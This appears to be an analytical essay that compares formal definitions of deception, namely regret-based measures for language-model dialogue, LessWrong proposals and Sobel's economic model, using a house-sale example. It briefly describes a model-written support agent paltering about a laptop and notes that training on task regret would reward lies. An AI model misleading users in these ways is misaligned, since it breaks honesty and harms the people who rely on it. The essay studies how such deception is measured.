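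The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* uses the logarithm to measure whether a signal has made a listener's beliefs less accurate. For the damp house, this gives a belief regret of ln 0.70 − ln 0.21, or about 1.22. With two possible states, using the logarithm instead of the plain probability never changes whether a speaker counts as deceptive, but it does change how serious each case is. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a loss of only 0.01 in plain probability, but with the logarithm it is as serious as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, because both halve the probability. The logarithm also gives infinite regret for a listener who becomes certain of something false.

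### The 2025 versions

In the 2025 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues used the name "deceptive regret" for a different quantity: the average distance the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction, after each of the speaker's utterances. They described this as following the 2024 work, but the new formula contains neither the listener's reward nor the true state. An honest seller and a lying one would both score 0.49 for telling the buyer that the house was "sound". The average would also be 0.49 for the investor whose adviser misled her and then corrected himself, although she ended with the belief she started with.

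They recognised the problem and criticised the measure for not separating updates towards the truth from updates away from it. The criticism holds for the 2025 formula but not for the original, where the true state appears in both sums.

The measure they proposed instead, belief misalignment, is much closer to the original idea. It is the increase in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth from the start of the conversation to the end, divided by the number of utterances from the speaker. In their experiments, they used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs. For the damp house, the buyer's distance from the truth rises from 0.30 to 0.79, so belief misalignment is 0.49, the same as her belief regret in the table. The two can differ in a longer conversation, because belief misalignment compares only the final beliefs with the first ones, while the 2024 formula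 adds up the effects at every step.

When the state consists of several facts, belief misalignment adds up the distances for all of them. Suppose the roof is new and the walls are damp, and the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The seller tells her, truthfully, that the roof is new and, falsely, that the walls are dry. If she is a naive listener who trusts him at 0.9, her probability for a new roof rises to 0.9 and her probability for damp walls falls to 0.1. Her total distance from the truth was 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and is now 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so belief misalignment is zero. But her probability for the true combination, a new roof and damp walls, has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09. With the logarithm, her belief regret is about 1.02, so the seller counts as deceptive. The logarithm seems better here, because a seller should not be able to cancel out a falsehood about the walls with a truth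 about the roof. In practice, though, adding up distances lets researchers see which facts the speaker misled her about.

### Combining the two kinds of regret

People may object both to losing money and to holding false beliefs, so in 2024 Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a combined regret. They report learning it by regression, presumably by weighting task regret and belief regret to best predict how deceptive participants in their user study judged the speaker to be. The abstract does not include the equation or the weights.

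Some weighting is necessary because the two quantities have different units. Multiplying all the buyer's rewards by ten would multiply her task regret by ten without changing the verdict, so the size of her task regret depends on an arbitrary scale. The unweighted sum of her task regret of 5 and her belief regret of 0.49 would therefore mean little.

Combined regret still fits the general definition if it is a weighted sum of the two regrets. The formula only adds, subtracts and averages rewards, so this sum is the regret of a listener who values good results and accurate beliefs in proportion to the weights. A regression may also add a constant, which would move the line between deceptive and altruistic away from zero.

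The weights matter most when the two kinds of regret have opposite signs. The buyer who refuses to view any damp house, but who would be happy in one that was cheap to repair, gains when the seller falsely tells her that the walls are dry. Her task regret is negative and her belief regret is positive. Whether the seller has deceived her then depends on how much weight her belief regret gets relative to her task regret. If the weights come from a regression, they reflect the judgments of the people who rated the conversations rather than her own.

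## Hard cases for the regret definition

Task regret and belief regret sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether a speaker has deceived the listener, and sometimes they lead to the same conclusion but most people would reject it. The regret definition has three premises, and different cases count against different ones. The first is that harm is necessary for deception, so a speaker who leaves the listener no worse off has not deceived her. The second is that harm is sufficient, so any speaker whose message leaves the listener worse off has deceived her. The third is that the speaker's intentions are irrelevant.

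### True statements that mislead and lies that help

So far the buyer has cared about a single fact, and a true statement about that fact cannot mislead her if she trusts the seller. A true statement can mislead her when she infers one fact from another. Abdulhai et al. (2025) imagine a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer assumes that it also has the many bedrooms she needs and goes to see it, but it lacks them. They also imagine a seller who falsely describes a small house as big, which leads the buyer to conclude, correctly, that it has many bedrooms. They left such correlations out of their experiments because they thought human raters would struggle to judge them reliably.

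One set of numbers can produce both results. Suppose the buyer cares only about bedrooms. Viewing is worth +10 to her if there are many and −5 if there are few, so her threshold for viewing is still 1/3. She thinks that 80% of big houses and 20% of small ones have many bedrooms, and that this house is big with probability 0.1. Her probability for many bedrooms is therefore

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

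and she would stay at home. The seller then says "big". She trusts him at 0.9, so her probability that the house is big rises to 0.5, and her probability for many bedrooms also rises to 0.5. She goes to view it.

| | Big house, few bedrooms ("big" is true) | Small house, many bedrooms ("big" is a lie) |
|---|---|---|
| Task regret | +5 | −10 |
| Belief regret, bedrooms only | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Belief regret, size only | −0.40 | +0.40 |
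| Belief regret, size and bedrooms together | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The truthful seller is deceptive and the liar is altruistic under task regret. Belief regret can give either answer, depending on which beliefs are included. The bottom row uses the probability she assigns to the exact combination of size and bedrooms, which rises from 0.02 to 0.10 for the first house and falls from 0.18 to 0.10 for the second.

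The signs in that row follow from how a naive listener updates her beliefs. When she hears a statement, she raises her probability for every state in which it is true and lowers it for every state in which it is false. A true statement therefore raises her probability for the actual state. Belief regret measured over the complete state can never be positive for a speaker who tells her only truths, and never negative for one who tells her a single lie. This brings back the falsehood test that Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to replace. They could avoid it by counting only the beliefs that matter to the listener's choice, but in this example belief regret would then give the same results as task regret.

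A naive listener also takes in only what the speaker states, while real listeners draw conclusions from how the speaker phrases it. The 2025 paper includes a conversation, written by a language model, in which a customer asks about a laptop's touchscreen and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all five features he wants, when it has only two. A naive listener would have learned nothing about the touchscreen from that reply, so measuring this kind of paltering requires a better model of the listener.

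If the truthful seller mentioned the size because he knew what the buyer would infer, most people would say that he deceived her, which matches the verdict from task regret. If he was only describing the house, they would probably say that he misled her by accident, but her task regret is still 5. This second case counts against the premise that harm is sufficient for deception.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that such problems need correlated facts. If the facts are independent and the buyer trusts the seller on average, they write, more correct information always raises her expected reward. But she can still lose on a particular house. Suppose viewing is worth +10 if the walls are sound and the street is quiet, and −5 otherwise. The buyer gives these facts independent probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, so she thinks there is an 18% chance of both and stays at home. If the seller truthfully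 says the walls are sound, her estimate rises to about 48% and she goes. If 60% of sound houses are on quiet streets, she gains 4 on average by viewing sound houses, but she loses 5 whenever the street is noisy. If the seller praises the walls only when the street is noisy, she loses 5 every time.

Helpful lies are harder to judge. In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues left open whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate about what matters for her task. A defender of task regret can say that the buyer found the bedrooms she wanted and has no grounds for complaint, but she might still reasonably stop trusting the seller about the next house.

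### False beliefs that cost nothing

Suppose the buyer again wants sound walls, but is too pessimistic for the seller's lie to get her out of the house. Her probability for "sound" rises only from 0.04 to about 0.27. Her task regret is zero and her belief regret is +0.23.

This looks like deception without harm, but a defender of task regret can reasonably reply that the seller lied to the buyer without deceiving her, since she still thinks the house is probably damp. A buyer who lives abroad makes a better counterexample. Her probability that the house is sound starts at 0.3, and she would lose 50 by travelling to a damp house, so she will travel only if that probability is above 0.83. The lie raises it to 0.79. She stays at home and loses nothing, but she now thinks the house is probably sound when it is damp. Most people would say that the seller has deceived her, although her task regret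 is zero.

A defender of the regret definition could extend the calculation to later choices, since the listener might recommend the house to a friend, but that helps only if she makes such a choice. Otherwise he has to use belief regret, which is +0.49, and accept that deception may harm the listener only by giving her a false belief. *ℵ-IPOMDP* avoids this problem because it treats false beliefs as the means by which a deceiver influences his victim and uses regret only to measure the harm.

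White lies raise the same problem, since people call a lie "white" when it is deceptive but harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that linguists presented to Ecuadorians. Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband, Jacobo, whether it looks good. He says yes, although he thinks it is ugly and too tight.

To apply the formula of Abdulhai and colleagues to this white lie, someone has to choose a reward for Teresa. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Jacobo likes the dress, and trusts him at 0.9. His answer raises her probability from 0.5 to 0.9, so her belief regret is +0.4. But she also enjoys thinking that he likes it. If this pleasure is worth 10 times her probability, it rises from 5 to 9, which is a regret of −4. If she values accuracy at w times her probability for the truth, her total regret is

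0.4w − 4

Jacobo is therefore deceptive if w is greater than 10 and altruistic if it is less. The formula can represent the case, but the choice of w determines the verdict. Ordinary speakers can call his answer a white lie without knowing how much Teresa values accuracy.

The 2025 paper also considers a nutritionist who might tell white lies to a patient who doesn't want to change his habits. If she persuades him to exercise by exaggerating how quickly it works, and he benefits, his task regret is negative but his belief regret is positive. An engineer who trained a program on task regret alone would encourage it to tell lies like this.

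A lie can be deceptive and still be justified. Someone who lies to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding makes the officers fail at their task, so the officers' task regret is positive and the speaker counts as deceptive. This classification seems right, and it does not imply that the speaker did anything wrong.

Some polite untruths do not deceive anyone. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" and expects him to understand that she does not want to see him. If he understands this, his beliefs become more accurate. A calculation that assumed a naive listener would score the servant as deceptive, because a naive visitor would take the words literally.

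### Honest speakers

An honest speaker can have a high regret score if the listener distrusts him. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.4 that a house is sound, which is enough for her to view it. She thinks the seller tells the truth with probability only 0.1, so she takes whatever he says as evidence for the opposite. The house is sound, and he says so. Her belief falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.07, so she stays at home and misses the gain of 10. Her task regret is +10, twice what the liar caused by sending the original buyer to a damp house, and her belief regret is +0.33.

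If he had falsely said "damp", her belief in "sound" would have risen to 0.86. She would have viewed the house as planned, with a task regret of zero and a belief regret of −0.46. An engineer who penalised either kind of regret would be training a program to lie to people who distrust it. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) reports a similar effect in a model of a deceiver and an interrogator, where strongly sceptical agents were prone to unintended deception.

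Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that belief misalignment can give wrong results if a listener misreads the speaker's intent or refuses to update, but say their setup avoids this because its listener is rational. Rationality is not enough, since the distrustful buyer is rational too. Their setup avoids the problem because its listener is naive.

A defender could therefore calculate every score as if the listener were naive. The honest seller would then have a task regret of zero and a belief regret of −0.46. But this would also clear a seller who takes advantage of the buyer's distrust. Suppose he wants to keep the sound house for his brother. He knows she will believe the opposite of what he says, so he tells her it is sound. This is the trick in the joke about the train to Pinsk, and most people would call it deception. The house, the message and the buyer's beliefs are the same as in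 the honest seller's case, so every regret score is the same too. The definition therefore counts both sellers as deceptive if the scores are calculated for the real listener, and neither if they are calculated for a naive one. No measure that uses only these quantities can distinguish the sellers, because they differ only in their intentions.

The 2024 model rules out honest mistakes by assuming that the speaker sees the true state. But the formula doesn't refer to what he believes. If a surveyor wrongly told the seller that his damp house was sound, and he passed this on to the original buyer, her task regret would be +5 and her belief regret +0.49, just as if he had lied. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by mistake, so a defender of the definition could accept this result. He could also keep the assumption, as the 2025 experiments do by giving the speaking program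 the relevant facts in its instructions, but outside such experiments a language model may not know the truth. *A criteron for deception*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses a test that would not count the mistaken seller as deceptive: a claim is deceptive if the speaker knows that it creates an inaccurate picture. But the test would count an honest seller as deceptive if he knew that the buyer distrusted him.

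### Judy, the all-knowing observer

Another LessWrong post, *Formalizing Deception*, independently arrives at a definition close to task regret and acknowledges its odd results. Alice, a police officer, is questioning Bob about a murder. She gains 1 if she convicts a guilty man or releases an innocent one, and loses 1 otherwise. Bob wants to go free either way. The post adds an imaginary observer, Judy, who shares Alice's goals but also knows whether Bob is guilty and how each of his actions affects Alice's decision. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide as though she had never made them.

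Judy never removes anything in practice. If she did, Alice might learn something from the gaps. For example, if Judy erased everything whenever Bob was guilty, an empty record would prove his guilt.

If the set contains everything Alice has observed, Judy's test is the same as asking whether Alice's task regret is positive. But Judy can also test part of a conversation to find which remark did the harm. The post points out that the results for single remarks may not match the result for the remarks together. Suppose Bob is innocent, but two separate facts each look bad enough to convict him. Removing one would not save him, so neither is deceptive alone, but the pair is. Or suppose Alice already thinks he is guilty, and he gives two alibis that contradict each other. She would have released him on either one, but after hearing both she convicts him. Each alibi is deceptive because she would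 have decided correctly without it, but the pair is not, because without both she would have convicted him anyway.

By the post's own account, honest answers can also count as deceptive if they contain "inconvenient truths". Suppose Alice thinks Bob is guilty with probability 0.4. Bob is innocent but truthfully says that he was the last person seen with the victim. If this is true of 70% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones, Alice's probability that he is guilty rises to 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.7, and she convicts him. Her task regret is +2, and her belief regret is +0.30.

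This is a stronger objection than the distrusted seller, because Alice may not have made any mistake, and her percentages could be exactly right. A defender can reply that the evidence helps her on average. If she convicts everyone who gives this answer, she gains 0.4 per suspect, whereas she would lose 0.4 per suspect by releasing them all. In general, free information cannot lower the expected reward of an agent whose probabilities are correct. But for the same reason, a seller who lies about one damp house in ten would not count as deceptive if we judged by averages, as long as buyers know how often he lies.

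Alice's mistakes also affect Judy's verdicts. Alice might, by chance, have questioned several guilty men who yawned and scratched their ears, and come to treat this as a sign of guilt. An innocent man's yawn would then count as deceptive. If Alice decided at random, Judy's verdicts would be random too. The post's author expects fewer odd results when the listener is competent, as in a game between good poker players.

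Under Judy's test, Bob can also lie without deceiving Alice. An innocent Bob might invent an alibi because the true one sounds weak. If Alice believes him and lets him go, he has not deceived her by this definition, although she is wrong about where he was. The author would like a definition that reflects both whether Bob is knowingly lying and how he affects Alice's decisions, but suspects that no single definition can. The author prefers the one based on decisions, because Alice cares more about deciding correctly than about having an accurate picture. If she needs a more accurate picture to decide well, Judy will take that into account.

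One commenter objected to Judy's test with an example. Alice believes there is an invisible dragon in her garage, and Bob falsely tells her that dragons can't stand the smell of motor oil. Alice remembers the puddle of oil under her car and stops believing in the dragon. She might still want Bob never to lie to her, even when a lie would improve her beliefs, but Judy's test gives her no way to express this preference. The regret formula has the same limitation, because the listener's reward depends on the state and her own action, not on what the speaker said. Adding a penalty for false statements would let her express the preference, but it would also bring back the falsehood test in another form.

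Another commenter argued that "deceptive" can describe either information that leads someone to believe something false or an action meant to give someone such information. The commenter thought Judy's test ignores Bob's beliefs because it uses the first sense. The commenter later withdrew the comment, but the distinction still shows that Judy's test does not quite fit either sense. Bob's invented alibi is deceptive in both senses, since it gives Alice a false belief and he means it to, but Judy would leave it in.

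### The premise each case counts against

The table gives belief regret over the complete state, and Jacobo's task regret is the regret in Teresa's pleasure.

| Case | Task regret | Belief regret | Likely ordinary verdict | Premise it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True "big", said without any plan to mislead | +5 | −0.08 | Misled by accident | Harm is sufficient |
| False "big" that leads to many bedrooms | −10 | +0.08 | Lied to, perhaps deceived | Harm is necessary |
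| Lie to the buyer abroad | 0 | +0.49 | Deceived | Harm is necessary |
| Jacobo's white lie | −4 | +0.40 | Deceived, but harmlessly | Harm is necessary |
| Honest seller whom the buyer distrusts | +10 | +0.33 | Not deceived | Harm is sufficient |
| Seller who exploits her distrust | +10 | +0.33 | Deceived | Intent is irrelevant, when set beside the honest seller |
| Seller who repeats a surveyor's mistake | +5 | +0.49 | Disputed | Harm is sufficient and intent is irrelevant, for those who say he did not deceive her |
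| Bob's inconvenient truth | +2 | +0.30 | Not deceived | Harm is sufficient |

The cases against necessity are the easiest to answer. Belief regret is positive in all of them, so a defender can count a false belief as a harm in itself and give it enough weight. This does not work for the distrusted seller, the mistaken seller or Bob, because both kinds of regret are positive in their cases, and so is any sum that gives each a positive weight. To avoid classifying them as deceptive, a defender would have to change what the listener's results are compared with, or take account of what the speaker knew or intended.

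## What the listener's beliefs are compared with

The regret definition compares the listener's results with those she would have had if she had acted on her prior beliefs. The economist Joel Sobel instead compares what the speaker said with the other things he could have said. Sobel also separates three questions that the regret definition combines. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, whether it is deceptive depends on the belief it produces, and whether it is damaging depends on the listener's payoff.

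### Lies, deception and damage

Sobel assumes that the speaker and listener share a language in which every set of states has a message meaning "the true state is in this set". A message is true if the true state is in its set and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. Calling a damp house "sound" is therefore a lie, whatever the buyer concludes from it. A large bet in poker has no accepted meaning, so it is neither true nor a lie, though it can still deceive.

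A message m is deceptive in state s if there is another available message n such that

b_m = p × b_n + (1 − p) × ρ

Here b_m and b_n are the listener's beliefs after messages m and n, p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability. The belief b_n must give the true state positive probability. Sobel calls b_m "further from the truth" than b_n when b_m is a mixture of b_n, with weight p, and ρ, with weight 1 − p.

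A message is strongly deceptive if the better belief lies on a straight line between the listener's belief and the truth:

b_n = p × b_m + (1 − p) × (certainty that the state is s)

Suppose a buyer knows that a house has damp in exactly one of three places: the cellar, the kitchen or the loft. The damp is actually in the cellar. One message would leave her with probabilities of 0.6 for the cellar, 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.2 for the loft. The table compares three other messages with this one.

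| Message | Cellar (true) | Kitchen | Loft | Verdict against 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Strongly deceptive |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Deceptive, but not strongly |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Not deceptive |

A message is deceptive if, compared with some other message, it makes the true state less likely relative to at least one false state and more likely relative to none. Sobel proves that this is equivalent to the mixture condition. Message X lowers the probability of the cellar, the true location, and divides the difference between the other two places in the proportions they already had. Message Y lowers it by the same amount but gives the kitchen a larger share. The cellar becomes less likely relative to the kitchen and no more likely relative to the loft, which is enough for deception. Message Z also lowers the cellar's probability, but it makes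 the cellar ten times as likely as the loft instead of three times, so it does not meet the condition in this comparison.

A message is damaging if another message would have led the listener to an action with a higher reward in the true state:

r_L(s, π_L(b_m)) < r_L(s, π_L(b_n)) for some available n

Damage covers only harm caused by the message. A seller who strips out the fireplaces before the sale harms the buyer, but not by what he tells her.

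### A lie the listener allows for

Sobel's simplest example has two states and two messages. In terms of the house sale, suppose half of all houses are sound. The seller always says "sound" about a sound house (message B in state 1). About a damp house (state 0), he says "sound" half the time and "damp" (message A) the other half. The buyer knows all this, so when she hears "sound", her probability that the house is damp is

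(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1/3

If the house is damp, saying "sound" is a lie, and it is strongly deceptive because "damp" would have made her certain of the truth. It is also damaging because, with her usual payoffs, she views the house and loses 5, when staying at home would have given her 0.

When her beliefs are compared with her prior, her probability for the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so belief regret is +1/6. But she would have viewed the house at a prior of 1/2 anyway, so the seller has failed to correct her choice without making it worse, and task regret is zero.

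The two approaches differ further if we score the seller's whole policy, as the regret formula does. When the house is damp, the buyer ends up certain of the truth half the time and assigns it probability 1/3 the other half, so her average belief in the truth is 2/3. Her average belief regret is −1/6, so the seller counts as altruistic even about damp houses. Under Sobel's definition, a single deceptive message in one state makes the seller's strategy deceptive.

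### Partial disclosure

Now suppose the damp is equally likely to be in the cellar, the kitchen or the loft. It is in the cellar, and the seller says it is in the cellar or the kitchen, which is true but not the whole truth. Sobel calls a listener credulous if she rules out every state that a message excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. The naive listener of Abdulhai and colleagues does the same if ε is zero. A credulous buyer therefore gives the cellar and the kitchen a probability of 1/2 each.

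She has learned something, so the seller is altruistic if her belief is compared with her prior. But he could have said "1", which would have given her the belief (1, 0, 0). Her actual belief, (1/2, 1/2, 0), is an equal mixture of that belief and a completely wrong one, (0, 1, 0), so the message is deceptive with p = 1/2. It is also strongly deceptive, as is any message that leaves her unsure when another would have made her certain of the truth.

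Suppose she sends a builder to one of the places, choosing at random among those she thinks equally likely, and gets a reward of 1 if he finds the damp.

| What the seller says | Probability for the truth, and her expected gain | Compared with her prior | Compared with saying "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she infers nothing | 1/3 | Neutral | Deceptive and damaging |
| "1 or 2" | 1/2 | Altruistic | Deceptive and damaging |
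| "1" | 1 | Altruistic | Neither |
| "2 or 3" | 0 | Deceptive | Deceptive and damaging |

Sobel's definition is the stricter one here. It covers omissions without a special rule, but it seems to cover too many of them. If the buyer understands that the seller is being vague, many people would call him evasive rather than deceptive. "Deceptive" fits better if she thinks he has told her all he knows, but her belief about the damp could be the same in both cases.

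Speakers do seem to distinguish partial truth from lying. In an experiment on conflicts of interest, *Deceptive Communication* found that speakers preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. This preference reflects what speakers mind doing, so it does not settle whether the listener has grounds for complaint.

### Two objections to the prior

Sobel considers comparing the listener's beliefs with her prior, but rejects this for two reasons. One is that a speaker could then count as deceptive even if his words made no difference. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is sound with probability 0.4, but she is so suspicious of sellers that her belief falls to 0.1 as soon as one calls, whatever he says. The house is sound, and she doesn't buy it. Her task regret is +10 and her belief regret is +0.3. But she would have believed the same thing after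 any message, so for Sobel the seller has not deceived her.

Sobel's other objection is that a speaker might be unable to avoid deceiving. Suppose another buyer also starts at 0.4, and her belief falls to 0.2 if the seller says "sound" and 0.1 if he says "damp". Both messages leave her further from the truth than her prior did. On Sobel's definition only "damp" is deceptive, and he proves that when there are finitely many messages, at least one is always non-deceptive. He admits that the objection applies only if the listener has the wrong model of the speaker's policy. If her model is right, her beliefs after his possible messages average out to her prior, so at least one message must leave the truth at least as probable as before.

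A defender of the prior could answer both objections by citing the 2024 paper's test of whether the listener would have done better without the interaction. The suspicious buyer would have, but then regret measures the harm done by the phone call, which is not what most people mean by deception. It would be better to replace her prior with the belief she would have had if the seller had rung and said nothing informative. The observer Judy in *Formalizing Deception* already makes a similar comparison when she asks what Alice would do without a particular remark.

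The best argument for using the listener's prior beliefs as the benchmark is that a speaker often cannot disclose everything. Abdulhai and colleagues designed their definition for such settings, and a seller with ten minutes to describe a house should not count as a deceiver just because he ran out of time. Sobel can reply that his definition compares a message only with other available messages. If the seller has time to mention two features, the benchmark is the beliefs he could have produced by mentioning two. He need not choose the best pair, because a buyer who learns about the roof and the walls has beliefs that are neither closer to the truth nor further from it, in Sobel's sense, than if she had learned about the garage and the garden.

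That reply deals with the seller who runs out of time, but not with one who mentions a single feature when he could have mentioned two. In the 2025 experiments, the seller could describe all five features in one message. Of his 243 possible messages, 31 contain nothing false but leave something out, including the message that says nothing. If a naive buyer starts with even odds on each feature, all 31 are deceptive under Sobel's definition, but none are if the buyer's resulting beliefs are compared with the prior.

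The prior is also easier to use. An evaluator needs to know only what the listener believed before and after the message, whereas Sobel's definition requires predicting what she would have believed after other messages, which are very numerous for a program that can produce any sentence. But if an engineer uses the prior, a program has no incentive to volunteer a crucial fact once it has said something mildly helpful. The prior can be the right benchmark for judging whether talking to the speaker left the listener better off, and Sobel's for judging whether the speaker could have served her better.

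The regret definition classes some honest speakers as deceptive, and changing the comparison point does little to correct this. If silence leaves the listener at her prior, then in a two-state problem any message worse than the prior is also worse than silence. Bob's truthful answer about the murder victim therefore still counts as deceptive if he could have declined to answer without Alice drawing any conclusion.

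Sobel makes another, more helpful change by defining deception in terms of the beliefs the speaker expects the listener to form. An honest seller who thinks the buyer trusts him is not deceptive when he calls a sound house sound, even if she secretly believes the opposite of what he says. A seller who exploits her distrust is deceptive, because he knows how she will react. The definition separates these two cases, which the regret scores could not. But the result is uncomfortable for an honest seller who knows that she distrusts him, since Sobel's definition favours telling her that the sound house is damp.

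### When deception must do harm

Sobel defines deception without reference to payoffs and then proves when deception leads to damage. Both of his main results assume that the listener chooses the best action given her beliefs.

Proposition 6 concerns a listener who has one correct action in each state and gets nothing for any other. The buyer who sends a builder to one place is an example, and the repairs can differ in value. If a message is deceptive, another message would have served every such listener at least as well. In the earlier table, Y gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the better message gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the buyer would choose the cellar after Y, she would also choose it after the better message, because the cellar's probability relative to each of the other two places is at least as high as it was after Y.

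Conversely, if a message is not deceptive, it is better for some listener of this type than any alternative that would give her a different belief. Message Z shows how a listener can gain from a belief that gives the truth less probability. Suppose repairing damp in the loft would be worth four times as much as repairing it elsewhere. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the buyer sends the builder to the loft, since 4 × 0.2 is more than 0.6, and he finds nothing. After Z, the loft's probability is only 0.05, so she sends him to the cellar, where the damp is.

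Proposition 7 drops the restriction on what the listener wants but requires strong deception. A strongly deceptive message is damaging whatever her preferences, provided the better message would have changed her choice. Ordinary deception does not guarantee damage. Suppose the buyer will pay for an inspection of the loft if she thinks there is more than a 15% chance of damp there. With beliefs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, she wastes money on the inspection, but after Y she doesn't buy it. Message X could not help any listener in this way, because it raises the probability of every false state in the same proportion. Conversely, a message that would be damaging whatever the listener wanted must be strongly deceptive.

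These results help explain when the weights in combined regret matter. They hold wherever the better belief comes from, so we can use the prior. Whatever the listener wants, her task regret from a single choice cannot be negative if a message moves her belief directly away from the truth, or positive if it moves her belief directly towards it. With only two states, every change in belief is in one of these two directions. So when the buyer cares only about whether the house is sound, task regret and belief regret never have opposite signs, and the verdict is the same for any positive weights.

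The signs can be opposite only if there are at least three states, as in the case of size and bedrooms, or if the listener gets a reward from the belief itself, as Teresa does when she thinks Jacobo likes her dress. Sobel's theorems don't give a neutral way to choose the weights in those cases.

Sobel extended this approach in a talk, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (2023). He kept the comparison with other available messages but no longer treated one version of "further from the truth" as standard. Instead, he defined deception by ranking beliefs, with a different ranking for each type of decision. He renamed his original condition "proportional deception" and restated Proposition 7 as a comparison of two beliefs: one is more strongly deceptive than the other exactly when it is more damaging relative to the set of all possible preferences. The table gives six of the rankings.

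| What the listener has to decide | Another message would have been less deceptive if it had | Sobel's name |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept an offer | Made her more confident of the right answer | Binary-action |
| Which option is correct, when some are worth more than others | Met the mixture condition | Proportional |
| Which option is correct, when all are worth the same | Made the truth her most probable state, when this one does not | Zenith |
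| How much to buy, when the truth is the worst case | Exaggerated less | Monotone |
| How to spread her bets, with logarithmic payoffs | Given the truth a higher probability | Kullback–Leibler |
| Unknown | Moved her belief straight towards the truth | Strong |

The Kullback–Leibler version, named after a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, ranks beliefs in the same order as belief regret over the complete state. Abdulhai and colleagues left open cases like that of the seller who falsely called a small house big and so led the buyer to the bedrooms she wanted. On Sobel's revised account, whether the seller is deceptive, compared with saying nothing, depends on what the buyer is deciding. He is not deceptive if she is only deciding whether the house has enough bedrooms to be worth viewing, but he is if she is betting on its exact description.

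This is a reasonable answer for a regulator who knows what customers are deciding, but it is less useful for a program that talks to people about many subjects. Sobel describes strong deception as the conservative choice, and it is the only one of the six definitions that guarantees harm, or at least no benefit, for every kind of listener. But when there are many states, it doesn't apply to most pairs of beliefs, because the two beliefs and the truth rarely fall on one line. At the end of the talk, he conceded that he now had perhaps too many definitions.

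### Exaggeration and deception that the listener expects

Suppose every seller in a town adds one bedroom when he describes his house, and every buyer knows it. A seller with three bedrooms says "four", and the buyer concludes that there are three. The seller has lied, because "four" has an accepted meaning, but he has not deceived the buyer. Sobel notes that people sometimes call this puffery, and gives inflated letters of recommendation as another example. Under the regret definition, the seller is also not deceptive if we use the buyer's actual beliefs, which have become more accurate. If we used the beliefs of a naive listener, who would take "four" literally, we would wrongly count the seller as deceptive.

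If a newcomer honestly says "three", the buyer will conclude that he has two. "Four" would have led her to the truth, so the honest statement is deceptive on Sobel's definition. Some people also distinguish lying from deceiving in practice. In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025) designed a laboratory game to separate a dislike of one from a dislike of the other. Many subjects lied to avoid deceiving the other player, and they estimate that 30% were averse to deception.

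Whether puffery deceives also depends on the audience. If some buyers come from another town and take "four" literally, the seller deceives them while informing everyone else.

In the bedroom example the buyer ends up with the truth, but Sobel shows that deception can survive even when the listener fully understands the speaker's policy. In what economists call an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the listener's beliefs fit the speaker's actual policy. Some economists hold that deception is impossible in equilibrium, because they define deception as creating beliefs that do not fit that policy. By that definition, the seller who lies about half his damp houses does not deceive the buyer when he says "sound", because she correctly believes that a third of the houses he calls sound are damp. But if this house is damp, he has still moved her belief away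 from the truth.

An example that Sobel takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász shows why a seller might settle on such a policy. Suppose the seller gains 1 by saying "sound" but loses 4 if a buyer checks and finds damp. If a quarter of buyers find a survey cheap enough to order, his expected gain from lying is 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 0, the same as from admitting the damp, so he is willing to lie some of the time. If he lied more often, more buyers would order surveys, and his expected gain from lying would fall below zero.

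A listener can prefer an equilibrium in which the speaker sometimes deceives her. If the buyer ignored the seller who lies about half his damp houses, she would view every house and gain 2.5 on average. By listening to him she gains 3.75, because he admits the damp in the other half and saves her some wasted trips. A fully honest seller would raise this to 5. Banning the deceptive message would help her if he became honest but hurt her if he stopped talking.

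Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, compare the listener's belief with a third point, the belief the speaker should have produced in equilibrium. They treat an equilibrium as a social norm that fixes what each message ought to convey. A speaker deceives if he departs from the norm in a way that distorts the listener's belief, and larger distortions reduce his utility more.

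In their opening example, the listener thinks an offer is good with probability 1/3 and accepts if that probability rises to at least 1/2. The speaker gains 1 whenever she accepts. If there is no penalty for deceiving her, he will say whatever persuades her, so she ignores him and rejects the offer, and he gains nothing. If the penalty equals the distortion in her belief, honesty can be an equilibrium, because calling a bad offer good would gain him 1 and lose him 1. He then earns 1/3 on average, since she accepts only the good offers.

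If the penalty for deceiving is high enough to deter him, he can do better still by adopting a norm of praising every good offer and half the bad ones. Praise then raises her belief that the offer is good to 1/2, so she accepts, and his average payoff rises to 2/3. When he praises a bad offer, her probability that it is bad falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and she accepts an offer she would otherwise have refused. This is deceptive under Sobel's definition and both kinds of regret. Eilat and Neeman do not count it as deception, because he did what she expected.

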